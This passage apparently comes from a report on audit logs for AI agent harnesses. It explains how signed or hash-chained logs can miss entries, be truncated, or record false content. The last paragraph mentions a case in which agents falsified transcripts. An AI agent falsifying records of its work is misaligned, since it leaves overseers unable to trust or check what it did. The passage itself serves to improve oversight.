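A signature also does not prove that the log is complete. If the harness never recorded that the preference was inserted into the model input, every signature would still be valid.

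Someone could also cut off the end of a hash-chained log without breaking the chain. Sharif's draft partly addresses this by ending each session with an entry that records the number of entries. If that final entry is missing, the auditor knows something is wrong, but not whether the software crashed or someone removed the end of the log.

The same doubt can arise in the middle of a log, for example if there is no entry for the manager's approval. Nian and colleagues suggest that the harness could mark the start and end of each phase. A start marker without an end marker would show that the approval process began, but if both are missing, the auditor still can't tell whether the harness skipped the process or failed to record it.

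A signed entry can also be false. If the harness had signed the transcripts that agents falsified in the Hugging Face case, the signatures would have been valid.
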